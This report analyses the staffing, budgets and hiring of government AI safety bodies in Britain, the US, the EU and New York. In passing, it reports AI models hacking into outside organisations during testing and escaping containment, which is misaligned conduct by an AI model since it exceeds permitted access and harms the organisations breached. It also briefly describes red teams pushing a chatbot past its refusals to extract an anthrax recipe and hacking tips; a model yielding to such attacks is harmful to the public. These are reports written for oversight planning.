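# Staffing Government AI Safety Bodies: Numbers, Hiring Speed and the Parent Department

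## The bodies, their parent departments and their present staff

A government AI safety body is a public unit that tests advanced AI models, collects safety reports from the companies that build them, or enforces rules against those companies. Britain announced its institute in November 2023, and the United States, the European Union and several US states now have their own bodies. Most are small, and most sit inside a far larger ministry or agency, called the parent department, which controls some of the unit's money, posts or reporting line.

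Staff numbers matter in these units because people have to attack the models, read the incident reports and build the cases for fines. There are few published staff figures, and they measure different things. The EU probably has a smaller testing team than the UK, although the two best-known staff totals are more than 140 people in Brussels and roughly 100 in London.

### Testing models, receiving reports, enforcing rules

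The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its main job is testing what AI models can do and how easily their safeguards can be bypassed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report of May 2026, describes four experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. After it refused, they ran an algorithm that put thousands of automated questions to it until it produced a recipe. The institute's red team, which simulates attacks, took only about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The companies receive the findings and voluntarily try to fix the faults and report back. AISI has no regulatory power, and the companies do not tell it how they train their leading models.

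The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Sources from the summer of 2026 still use the second name. The center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. Companies take part voluntarily, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let the center examine models before and after release. Developers often provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see the model's underlying capabilities. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations.

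CAISI also coordinates other agencies. In slides from March, NIST (2026) described a taskforce on national security testing that the center chairs, with members from the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the center.

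The European AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act from within the European Commission, as the Commission's *European AI Office* explains. The Act gives the Commission power to evaluate general-purpose models (those that serve many uses, like the models behind chatbots), request information and corrective measures from their providers, and impose sanctions. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* dates the start of these powers to 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for practices that the Act prohibits, and €15 million or 3% for other breaches. Because the office may have to defend such fines in court, it needs lawyers and case handlers as well as testers, which is why its staff list differs from AISI's.

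In New York two units share one law. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Mondaq, a legal news service, sets out what the companies must send in:

- A report of any critical safety incident within 72 hours. Examples are a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or a theft of the model's internal parameters with the same result. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one has.
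- A separate warning to a law enforcement or public safety agency within 24 hours, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Every three months, from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own internal use of its models.

The incident reports and the summaries go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (the DIGIT Office), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The office also writes the detailed regulations and, from January 2028, reports to the governor and legislature. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, so the number of reports will not depend only on how many companies the law covers.

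The state attorney general is responsible for penalties, which can be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. On 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to lead that enforcement. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) places it in her office's Economic Justice Division. The unit will also enforce other AI laws, develop policy proposals and give technical help to investigations elsewhere in the office. A count of New York's RAISE Act staff therefore has to include two units with different parent departments.

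California's earlier law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It gives developers 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. Developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. Illinois has a similar law. Crowell & Moring considers the three laws together a de facto national standard for incident reporting.

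### Why the units sit inside larger departments

A government can open a testing laboratory much faster inside an existing department than as a standalone body, because a minister or cabinet secretary can usually do so without waiting for a new law. CAISI is the clearest example. It has been testing models for years, but in mid-2026 still no statute defined its duties. Its mandate rested on a designation by the Commerce Secretary and on seventeen tasks from the White House's AI Action Plan. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that the House Science Committee had voted unanimously for a bill to establish the center in law.

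The legal powers a body uses often belong to its parent. The AI Act gives powers to the Commission, and the AI Office acts on the Commission's behalf. New York's law made the Department of Financial Services a regulator of large AI developers in general, not just the financial firms it normally supervises.

A parent department can also lend staff. New York had financial regulators with expertise in cybersecurity, technology regulation and AI working on the RAISE Act before the DIGIT Office had any full-time employees. The parent also supplies payroll, legal advice, procurement and buildings. A unit of a few dozen people would spend a good part of its budget on these if it had to provide them itself.

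The drawback is that the parent department has its own mission. The Commerce Department's is to promote economic growth, and Transformer reported that some members of Congress had discussed moving the center to the Department of Energy, War or State because that mission could conflict with safety. The organisation chart also doesn't always show who gives the instructions. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, although at the end of September NIST's page still listed the center as reporting to the NIST Director.

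### What the staffing terms mean

**Headcount** is the number of people a body employs, whatever hours they work. **Full-time equivalent (FTE)** converts their hours into full-time jobs, so two half-time employees make a headcount of two and an FTE of one. An **authorised post** is a job that the budget or the department permits, whether or not anyone holds it. The **vacancy rate** is the share of authorised posts that nobody holds, so a unit with 50 authorised posts, 40 of them filled, has a vacancy rate of 20%.

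PEF's *DFS FY26 Narrative* (2025), a public employees' union's summary of the governor's budget proposal, reports a recommended workforce of 1,441, an increase of 50, for the Department of Financial Services, the DIGIT Office's parent. This is the number of jobs the governor wanted to permit. To reach it, the department expected to lose 194 people and fill 244 posts, so the number actually at work could differ, depending on the month and how fast hiring went. The summary lists 94.66 contract employees separately, and the decimals suggest a count of full-time equivalents (FTEs).

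The AI bodies' staff figures count people but not posts, so none of them yields a vacancy rate. On 30 September 2026, CAISSI's careers page listed all six of the center's teams as not hiring. Every post may have been full, or there may equally have been empty posts and no money to fill them.

A body can have a high vacancy rate because it has created new posts, even if nobody has left. Politis reported that the AI Office's safety and compliance units together employed 71 people and expected about 40 more positions during 2027. If all 40 opened on the same day, at least 36% of the two units' posts would be vacant.

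**Technical staff** are employees who test models or judge technical evidence, rather than do policy, legal or administrative work. NIST's vacancy notice for a job at CAISI, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, lists duties that include evaluating US and foreign systems, running machine-learning experiments, maintaining the test software, and assessing cyber, biological and chemical risks with other teams. The job also includes briefing government officials, so it partly overlaps with policy work.

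European officials use a looser description. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen was asked in the European Parliament whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She replied that the AI Office had over 40 people in its safety unit, "the majority of whom have technical backgrounds". That phrase covers past work, so it would include a former security engineer who now drafts guidance.

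### Staff and budgets in late 2026

The only public staffing figure for the DIGIT Office is one full-time hire, reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company, joined as deputy director. The ASSET Unit has no public staffing figure. Ten days after the unit was announced, Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported that the attorney general was still looking for attorneys to staff it.

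| Body | Parent department | Legal powers | Latest staff figure | Budget | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None; companies give access voluntarily | AI Security Institute: more than 100 technical staff; total not published | AI Security Institute: £66 million a year | Undated web page |
| CAISSI (US) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | None; companies give access voluntarily | Not published | Roll Call: up to $10 million for fiscal 2026; Transformer: about $15 million with a loan | Mid-2026 |
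| AI Office (EU) | European Commission, directorate-general DG CNECT | Can evaluate models, demand information and corrective measures, impose fines | Pisonero Hernández: more than 140, over 40 of them in the safety unit; Politis: 71 in the safety and compliance units | Not published | Mid-2026 |
| DIGIT Office (New York) | Department of Financial Services | Receives reports, registers developers, writes regulations | Spangler: first full-time hire; total not published | Not published; WRFA: developers pay assessments | 21 September 2026 |
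| ASSET Unit (New York) | Office of the Attorney General, Economic Justice Division | Leads enforcement of the RAISE Act | Not published | Not published | November 2026 |

The totals in the staff column are not directly comparable, because about half of the AI Office's 140 people work on something other than safety or compliance. The office has six units. Two of them, Regulation and Compliance, and AI Safety, have 71 people between them and do work that resembles AISI's or a regulator's. The other four cover robotics and research excellence, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health and life sciences. Part of the office's job is to promote the use of AI in Europe.

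The gap is wider among technical staff. AISI says it has more than 100. The AI Office's safety unit has "over 40" staff, and the technical majority could be as few as two dozen people. The compliance unit, which has about 30 staff by subtraction, may include some more, but it is unlikely to have enough engineers to close the gap. The EU therefore probably has the smaller testing team, despite its larger total staff.

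Official figures can be out of date. The Commission's own page still gives "more than 125" staff, although it also mentions a political agreement of 7 May 2026. That wording is consistent with the figure of 140, but anyone who took 125 as the current number would undercount by 15 people, equal to about a third of the safety unit's staff.

Two of the British figures conflict. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI had "roughly 100 employees", but the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. Perhaps the newspaper mistook the technical figure for the total, or the institute grew between the two counts. The institute's number deserves more trust for technical staff because it comes from the employer, but it is only a minimum, and the full headcount must be higher by an unknown amount.

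New York's "one" is the least useful number in the table because it leaves out the Department of Financial Services staff who were already on the job and the further full-time employees the state promised for "the coming weeks and months". Later counts may instead be too high. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) reports that the governor proposed the DIGIT Office as a central authority for digital safety in general, including social media, chatbots and algorithmic pricing. Its future total could therefore include many people who don't handle frontier developers' reports. California's emergency office is an extreme case of this problem, since its total staff gives no indication of how many people deal with AI incidents.

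All of these counts also omit people outside the bodies, who may do a good deal of the work. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission's directorate, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. CAISSI can draw on specialists in the agencies on its taskforce.

### Estimating CAISSI's headcount

NIST describes CAISI's teams as "small" on its careers page but gives no headcount for any team or for the whole center.

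One estimate of the center's staff is based on the size of Britain's AISI. Transformer wrote in mid-2026 that AISI had more than three times the center's staff. That would give the center at most 33 people if AISI had 100, or fewer than 50 if AISI had 150. Transformer did not publish the headcounts behind the ratio, so the estimate is only as accurate as the figure assumed for AISI.

Staff numbers can also be checked against budgets. CBO (2024), the budget office of the US Congress, assumed an average annual cost of $250,000 per person when it priced a bill that would have given NIST three more employees for work on AI security incidents. At that rate, $10 million pays for 40 people and $15 million for 60. But AI specialists cost more. For technical experts at the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, CBO used about $390,000 each for salary, benefits and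 operating expenses. At that rate, the same budgets pay for about 25 and 38 people.

| Annual funds | At $250,000 per person | At $390,000 per person |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 40 | about 25 |
| $15 million | 60 | about 38 |

These are the numbers of people the center could employ if it spent all its money on staff, but it also has to buy computing time and outside services. On the other hand, the calculation excludes anyone whose salary another agency pays. "A few dozen" is consistent with both checks. A more precise figure would have to come from NIST.

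### Six times, eight times or forty-eight times the budget

Two competent news reports from the same year disagree about the size of the gap between the British and American budgets. Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. An Associated Press report of 8 November 2026, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's.

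The main difference is what each counted on the American side. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026. The center also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. Transformer spread the loan over two years and added half of it to the appropriation, for a total of $15 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, gives the same figure for the center's operating budget. AISI's £66 million is roughly $88 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used in May (about $1.33 to the pound). That is 5.9 times the center's $15 million, hence "almost six".

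The Associated Press left the loan out. Dividing 88 by 10 gives 8.8, so the AP may have rounded down to eight or used a slightly lower British figure.

Both methods are defensible. The $15 million figure is right for what CAISSI could spend in 2026, but $10 million is a better guide to what it can count on once the loan has run out, which is what matters to a manager who wants to offer somebody a permanent job. The House committee's bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. As with an authorised post, this would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

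The New York Times described AISI as "backed by £360mil of government money", about $480 million, and in the same sentence gave the American center about $10 million "this year". The British figure is total backing and the American one covers a single year, so it would be misleading to conclude that Britain spends 48 times as much. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, separates Britain's total backing, £240 million from the government in 2025, from its annual budget of about £66 million.

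Budgets also do not translate directly into staff numbers. On Transformer's figures, AISI had almost six times the money and more than three times the people, so it had up to twice as much money per employee. Some of its resources go to outside research, for which it mobilises more than £15 million in grants. It also has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. A comparison of annual budgets leaves out this access unless the £66 million includes its cost.

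The British figure may already be out of date. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI without stating over how many years. Spread over three years, the money would raise the institute's annual funding by £40 million to about £106 million, or fourteen times CAISSI's appropriation at the same exchange rate. Spread over five, it would add £24 million a year and bring the total to twelve times CAISSI's appropriation.

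## Working out how many staff a body needs

The number of staff a body needs depends on its tasks, not on how many its budget allows. Planners can estimate the need by adding up the expected hours of work, copying the staffing of a similar regulator, or finding the smallest team that covers every necessary skill and shift. An office that only reads companies' filings might need six people, while published targets for the EU's supervision of general-purpose models are 160 and 200.

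### Adding up the workload

The workload method multiplies the number of cases of each kind by the hours one case takes, adds the results, and divides by the hours that one employee can spend on cases in a year:

**staff = sum of (cases per year × hours per case) ÷ productive hours per person**

Productive hours are fewer than paid hours. A 40-hour week comes to 2,080 paid hours a year. With 25 days of leave, 11 public holidays and 5 days of sickness, 1,752 remain. Training, meetings and administration could easily take another 250, which leaves about 1,500 productive hours.

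This example uses an office that reads the filings of ten large AI developers and doesn't test models itself. It resembles New York's DIGIT Office, but every input below, including the 1,500 hours, is an assumption chosen to show the arithmetic. Each developer sends four risk summaries and releases three models a year, and together the ten have two incidents a month. The office also reviews each developer's written safety policy, called a framework, once a year.

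| Work | Cases per year (assumed) | Hours per case (assumed) | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly risk summaries | 40 | 80 | 3,200 |
| Reports on new models | 30 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Incident reports | 24 | 100 | 2,400 |
| Framework reviews | 10 | 120 | 1,200 |
| All work | | | 8,000 |

Dividing 8,000 hours by 1,500 gives 5.3 full-time equivalents. The decimal looks more precise than it is, as a change to one input at a time shows:

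| Change to the example | Total hours | Staff (FTE) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 5.3 |
| Twice as many incidents | 10,400 | 6.9 |
| An incident takes 300 hours, not 100 | 12,800 | 8.5 |
| The public sends 500 reports a year, at 4 hours each | 10,000 | 6.7 |
| Each person has 1,200 productive hours, not 1,500 | 8,000 | 6.7 |

The hours per incident matter most and are the hardest to guess. One report might describe a fault that the developer has already fixed. Another might resemble Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). An office could spend far more than 100 hours working out how the models got out and whether the company's account was right.

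A new office has no timesheets. It can time its staff on the first dozen filings and revise the estimate, but if it has too few people, they will read each filing quickly. The timesheets will then show few hours per case, and the formula will wrongly indicate that the office has enough staff.

The formula also uses annual averages, but work arrives unevenly. The ten developers' quarterly summaries, which take 800 hours to read, would probably all arrive at about the same time. Five people, each with about 34 productive hours per week at work, would need nearly five weeks to read them if they did nothing else.

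Incidents also come in clusters. If they happened independently, at an average of two a month, there would be a 48% chance of at least one month in the year with five or more, according to the Poisson distribution (the standard formula for counts of random events). Five incidents would take 500 hours, and a team of five has only 625 productive hours in an average month. Real incidents probably cluster more than this, because companies build similar systems and run similar tests. For example, Anthropic's disclosure came just days after OpenAI announced that its own models had hacked another company.

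Finally, the example leaves out work that doesn't come in as a case. The DIGIT Office also has to write regulations, register developers and report to the legislature, and somebody has to manage the staff. If these duties took 3,000 hours a year, the office would need 7.3 people.

### Cover at night and at weekends

To keep one seat occupied for all 8,760 hours of a year, an office needs about 5.8 people (8,760 ÷ 1,500 hours per person). That is more than the example office needs for all its reading. If the rules require two people on duty at all times, the office needs 11.7.

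Staff would spend most of that time waiting. Office hours cover 2,080 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so if incident reports arrived evenly around the clock, about 18 of the 24 would come in at night or at a weekend. The office would be employing roughly 4.5 people to have someone on duty for those 18 reports a year.

The usual alternative is on-call duty, in which one employee stays at home by the phone and promises to respond within, say, an hour. This is enough if calls are rare, an hour's delay does little harm, and one person can judge by phone whether to wake anyone else. The DIGIT Office's incident reports seem to meet these conditions, because developers have 72 hours to file them and the more urgent warnings go to a law enforcement or public safety agency.

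A permanently staffed seat makes sense where somebody has to watch live data, make decisions within minutes, or answer calls most nights. An emergency agency that already staffs a duty desk for fires and floods can also take AI warnings at little extra cost, provided that an AI specialist is on call for the duty officer to ring.

On-call duty also takes up staff time. In an office of five, each person would be on call one week in five, and more often when a colleague was on leave. Someone who has worked half the night can't do a full day's reading afterwards.

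### The smallest team with every necessary skill

A body that tests models needs staff with skills that reviewing filings doesn't require. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph 2026) explains that the AI Office can evaluate a model directly if the company's documents are insufficient. It can demand access through an API or to the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The public side then needs someone who knows how to use that access.

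Four skills are hard to do without:

- **Cybersecurity.** These specialists try to get past a model's safeguards and judge whether the model could break into a real network.
- **Biology, with some chemistry.** When a chatbot produces a recipe for anthrax, only a biologist can tell whether it would work.
- **Evaluation engineering.** Engineers write and maintain the software that puts thousands of questions to a model, gives it tools and scores the results. They also know when a poor score comes from a faulty test.
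- **Law.** Lawyers draft the demands for access, protect trade secrets and prepare findings that can survive in court.

A body needs at least two people for each skill, or eight in total, because people fall ill, take holidays and resign, and because a finding that a model is dangerous needs a second expert to check it.

The workload formula doesn't account for this floor. By the formula, a body might need only a half-time biologist, but if it hires just one, it has nobody to cover biology when that person is away. A small unit's size therefore depends mostly on the number of skills it needs, and a large unit's on the number of cases. The filing office in the example would need eight people rather than 5.3 to have two of each specialist. It could hire fewer if some employees had two skills, or if it borrowed a biologist from another agency for the few files that need one.

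Offices that never test a model still need some of this expertise to write rules. In Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the Cambridge researcher Harry Law argued that setting a threshold for computing power, or specifying what an auditor must be able to check, requires people who understand in detail how companies train and release models.

Testing also takes far more hours than reading. Suppose one evaluation occupies the six technical people in the team of eight for four weeks. They are at work roughly 44 weeks a year, so they could complete 11 evaluations. But they would also have to build new tests as models outgrew the old ones, and if that took half their time, they could complete only five or six. At that rate, the body would need about 22 technical staff to test 20 models a year, plus the lawyers. These inputs are again assumptions,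 but a body with this workload would be about four times the size of the office that only reads.

The total number of technical staff doesn't show whether a body has all the skills it needs. Commission Vice-President Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the AI Office's safety unit had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", as Pisonero Hernández reported. A unit of 40 with 20 security specialists and one biologist would have plenty of technical staff but fewer biologists than the minimum.

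The floor is also a reason to pool specialists. If each of the EU's 27 countries wanted its own team of eight, they would need 216 specialists, many of them for work that arose a few times a year. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving its AI Office more of the supervision, partly because national authorities had trouble finding such people. Similarly, Poland plans to put enforcement of the AI Act in one authority, partly because the state can't match private salaries, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*. The authority's board includes members from the competition, financial, broadcasting and telecoms regulators to provide the industry knowledge that a general authority would lack.

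### Comparing with the Digital Services Act team

The obvious comparison for the AI Office is the team that enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission itself supervises platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most of the team works in DG CNECT, the same directorate-general as the AI Office. Like the AI Office, the team can demand information, open formal proceedings and impose fines. Christoph calls it the closest precedent for how the AI Office might use its powers.

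The best-known staff figure for the team is 200, which *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) reports as Virkkunen's promise for the end of 2025. According to PYMNTS, there were 23 designated services in 2024, and their providers received about 100 requests for information that year. With 200 staff, the team would have 8.7 employees per service, and there were a little over four requests per service. The team would have somewhat more staff per company, since Google had five of the services and Meta had two.

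The number of staff the AI Office would need under this ratio depends on which companies it counts. Transformer reported that 27 companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models by mid-September 2025. At 8.7 staff per company, the Office would need 235 people. But many of those companies don't build the most powerful models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI, who wants the Commission to concentrate on the small number of providers that do. If there are ten of them, the same ratio gives 87 people.

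The two kinds of work also differ, because a platform investigation needs data scientists and lawyers but not people who can attack a model's safeguards or judge a recipe for a pathogen. In one reporting period the European Commission recruited 51 people for DSA enforcement, including legal and policy officers, data scientists, project managers, communications officers and budget specialists. An AI team would need most of these roles, plus people to test the models.

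The figure of 200 was a promise, and the team in 2025 was probably well short of the number the Commission had budgeted for. Penfrat, in a social-media post that quotes Politico, wrote that the Commission's staff costs for the DSA that year were about €8 million below its estimate, which he took as a sign that it had trouble hiring. The Commission's financial plans for the AI Office put a contract employee or seconded national expert at about €101,000 a year and a permanent official at €188,000. At those rates, €8 million would pay for roughly 43 to 79 people for a year. Late starting dates or cheaper grades could explain some of the underspend.

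A headcount also leaves out what the team buys. The Commission charged platforms €58.2 million in fees to pay for its enforcement in 2025 (Euronews, 2025). Two hundred employees would cost between €20 million and €38 million at the AI Office's rates, leaving at least €20 million of the fees for IT systems, outside contracts and administration. An AI team of 200 without such a budget could do less.

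The bigger weakness of any comparison is that the comparator may have the wrong number of staff. The DSA's obligations applied to the largest platforms from August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. The first fine took two years of investigation, according to MLex's *As EU DSA enforcement ramps up, 2026 will be a crucial year*. The delay might come from too few investigators, the procedural rights any company has, or political caution. It would make sense for the AI Office to aim higher than 200 staff only if the cause was too few investigators, and we can't tell from the staff numbers whether it was.

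### Where the targets of 160 and 200 come from

Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, called in December 2024 for more than 200 staff in the AI Office's compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. The whole office then had about 85 people, about 30 of whom worked on implementing the Act. Voss based his number on comparisons, and his article contains no count of cases or hours. He pointed to the DSA team's target of 200, asked for the same ambition on AI, and noted that Britain's AISI had more than 150 staff.

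Voss's claim that Britain already had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight is weaker than it looks, because it compares AISI's entire staff, including policy and operations teams, with 30 people in Brussels. In August 2025, AISI said it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. If the technical share was the same when Voss wrote in late 2024, AISI had around 54 technical staff, fewer than twice the 30 in Brussels. But as Voss noted, AISI has no law to enforce, so the AI Office needs lawyers and case handlers that AISI can do without.

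His deadline is also hard to defend on workload alone. The Commission couldn't investigate or fine model providers until August 2026, so a team of 200 would have had no enforcement cases for seven months. The team would still have had to write guidance and train people, which is a reason to hire some staff early, though perhaps not all 200.

The other target comes from Pour Demain, a think tank. Christoph reports that it judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He does not give the calculation behind the target, which covers model supervision alone. In 2025 the AI Office had about 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more, which would also have made about 160, but that total covers all its units, including those that promote AI.

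The Commission's own estimate covers yet another set of tasks. In November 2025, the Commission proposed making the AI Office responsible for many AI systems as well as models. These systems include chatbots built by the same company as the underlying model, and AI features inside very large platforms. The extra work includes examining training data and source code, handling complaints and serious incidents, supervising tests in real conditions and imposing penalties. The Commission estimated that this would require 53 full-time equivalents, 15 from existing staff and 38 new. The 15 are five contract staff with legal and procedural experience, five officials, three people to run a supervised test environment for new products, and two for IT tools.

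At 1,500 hours each, 53 people can work 79,500 hours a year. Whether that is enough depends on how many AI systems fall under the office, which the Commission's statement lists as an indicator to monitor once the work has begun. Fortune reported in July 2026 that the office was adding 38 people, the same number as in the proposal. If those are the same posts, they bring the office little closer to Pour Demain's 160, because the Commission requested them for work on AI systems and Pour Demain counted only people supervising models.

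A workload estimate for model supervision gives a way to test both targets. Some of its case numbers have a basis in the record:

- The office deals with perhaps 60 providers. Besides the 27 that had signed the code, it sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026 to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. A further set of requests, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. (Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, and Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, to 24 August.)
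- The DSA team's providers received about 100 information requests in a year.
- Eight investigations is the number of companies or sites that two accounts of DSA enforcement name between them. Christoph lists X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) adds four pornography sites against which the Commission opened proceedings in May 2025.

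The remaining case numbers and all the hours are assumptions. An investigation at 9,000 hours a year means six people working on nothing else.

| Work | Cases per year | Hours per case (assumed) | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine compliance files | 60 | 100 | 6,000 |
| Information requests | 100 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Model evaluations, including new tests | 20 (assumed) | 1,600 | 32,000 |
| Serious incidents | 30 (assumed) | 200 | 6,000 |
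| Contested investigations | 8 | 9,000 | 72,000 |
| All work | | | 122,000 |

This comes to 81 people, or 98 with another 20% for managers and support staff. The estimate omits some duties. For instance, the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the AI Office also enforces the Act's bans on certain AI practices.

Investigations account for well over half the hours. The office would need 40 people if it ran none, 160 if it ran about 17 at once, and 200 if it ran about 22. Both caseloads are high for a regulator whose most important targets may be ten companies.

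Pour Demain's figure of 160 is easier to justify because it is for 2030. If the office were then evaluating 40 models a year instead of 20 and had 12 investigations open, it would need about 152 people. So 160 is a reasonable planning figure for an office that expects the number of models to double and intends to take companies to court. For 2026, 160 looks too high and 200 even more so, unless each case takes many more hours than assumed in the table. That is possible, since no AI Act case against a model provider has yet ended in a fine.

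In mid-2026 the two relevant units had a total of 71 people and expected about 40 more. Those 111 people would meet the estimated need of 98 if they all supervised models. If most of the 40 fill the posts for AI systems, about 70 people remain to supervise models, which is enough for the routine work and about four investigations.

### The case for a small office

New York may need far fewer than 100 people, because a narrow reporting law leaves most of the work to the companies. They assess their own models, write the reports and decide when an incident has occurred, and the state reads what they send. The RAISE Act covers few companies, and it assigns penalties to the attorney general's separate unit. On this view, five or six people is a realistic size for the filing office, and the staff of a larger one would struggle to find enough to do.

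The EU's first requests support part of the argument. The EU wrote to more than 30 companies, but they all had the same gap in their paperwork, so the questions could be largely the same. If each reply took 40 hours to read and check, 30 replies would take 1,200 hours, less than one employee's year. A contested investigation that occupies six people for two years takes 18,000 hours, as much as 450 such replies. A state that plans to contest little can do without most of the staff.

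The argument is weaker when it comes to how well staff can assess the reports. A developer may state in its risk summary that its safeguards worked, and a reader without technical knowledge can check only that the summary arrived on time and has all its sections. If the legislature wanted only a public record of incidents, that check is enough, and two or three administrators could probably run the office. But if it wanted the state to notice false or careless reports, the office needs at least some of the specialists that a testing body has, and it needs them in pairs.

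The example office would need five or six people to handle its workload, or seven with regulations and management included, but eight to cover the minimum mix of skills. Eight people could also share the on-call phone, each taking it one week in eight. The office would need more staff if incidents regularly took 300 hours each, which it should know after its first year of reports.

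## How a post is filled and how long it takes

Governor Kathy Hochul announced the DIGIT Office's first full-time employee about nine months after she signed the law that the office carries out. More than half of that time passed before New York adopted a budget for the office, so faster recruitment could have removed only part of the delay.

A government post usually goes through seven stages: approval, job description, advertisement, assessment, offer, vetting and the first day at work. Published hiring times often cover only some of these stages. A planner who assumes they cover the whole process will greatly underestimate how many of the unit's posts will be empty.

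### From approval to the first day

Before a testing body can recruit a second biologist, its manager needs an authorised post and the money to pay for it. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) cites a November report by an association of chief information officers, in which 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge. The report covered how states manage AI in general, so it doesn't show how many safety units lack money or staff.

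The manager and the human resources staff then write a job description, which sets the grade and the minimum qualifications. For the lower of two grades on its Frontier Assessment team, CAISI asked for a year of specialised experience equivalent to GS-12, a fairly senior level on the federal scale. The higher grade required a year equivalent to GS-14, and degrees did not count towards either requirement.

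The advertisement has to stay open long enough for people to see it. CAISI's *Apply on USAJobs* lists a research scientist job on another team as open for 25 days, from 4 to 29 December 2025. NIST posted the announcement on its own website on 19 December, ten days before the deadline. The center also had a form for people interested in future jobs, but it was not an application, so anyone who filled it in and waited for a call would have missed the vacancy.

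Assessment includes checking minimum qualifications, reading applications and interviewing. By the time the employer makes an offer, the best candidate may no longer be available. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on AI risk, told Transformer that hiring at the EU AI Office took several months and that the office lost potential recruits who accepted other jobs while they waited.

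Vetting usually follows the offer. It can include checks on identity, criminal record, finances and foreign contacts, and it takes longer if the employee will see classified material. Candidates often do not resign from their current jobs until they pass, so their notice period begins only after vetting ends.

An internal appointment avoids most of these stages. StateScoop reported that New York's attorney general chose Cristy Phillips, already special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead the ASSET Unit. The appointment gave the unit a head without an outside search, but it added no staff to the attorney general's office, which may still need to fill Phillips's old post.

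### Four governments' hiring routes

The order of the stages differs between governments. In Brussels and Albany, candidates for many permanent posts must pass a general competition or examination before any unit can offer them a job.

| Employer | Usual route to a permanent post | A more flexible route |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agency | Human resources staff rate and rank applicants, veterans get preference, and a manager chooses from those at the top | Direct-hire authority |
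| UK civil service | The department holds an open competition and appoints on merit | Some short fixed-term appointments without a full competition |
| European Commission | Candidates pass an EU competition and join a reserve list, from which departments choose | Fixed-term contract posts with a shorter selection |
| New York State | Candidates pass a civil service examination and join a list, from which agencies choose | Posts that the state exempts from examinations |

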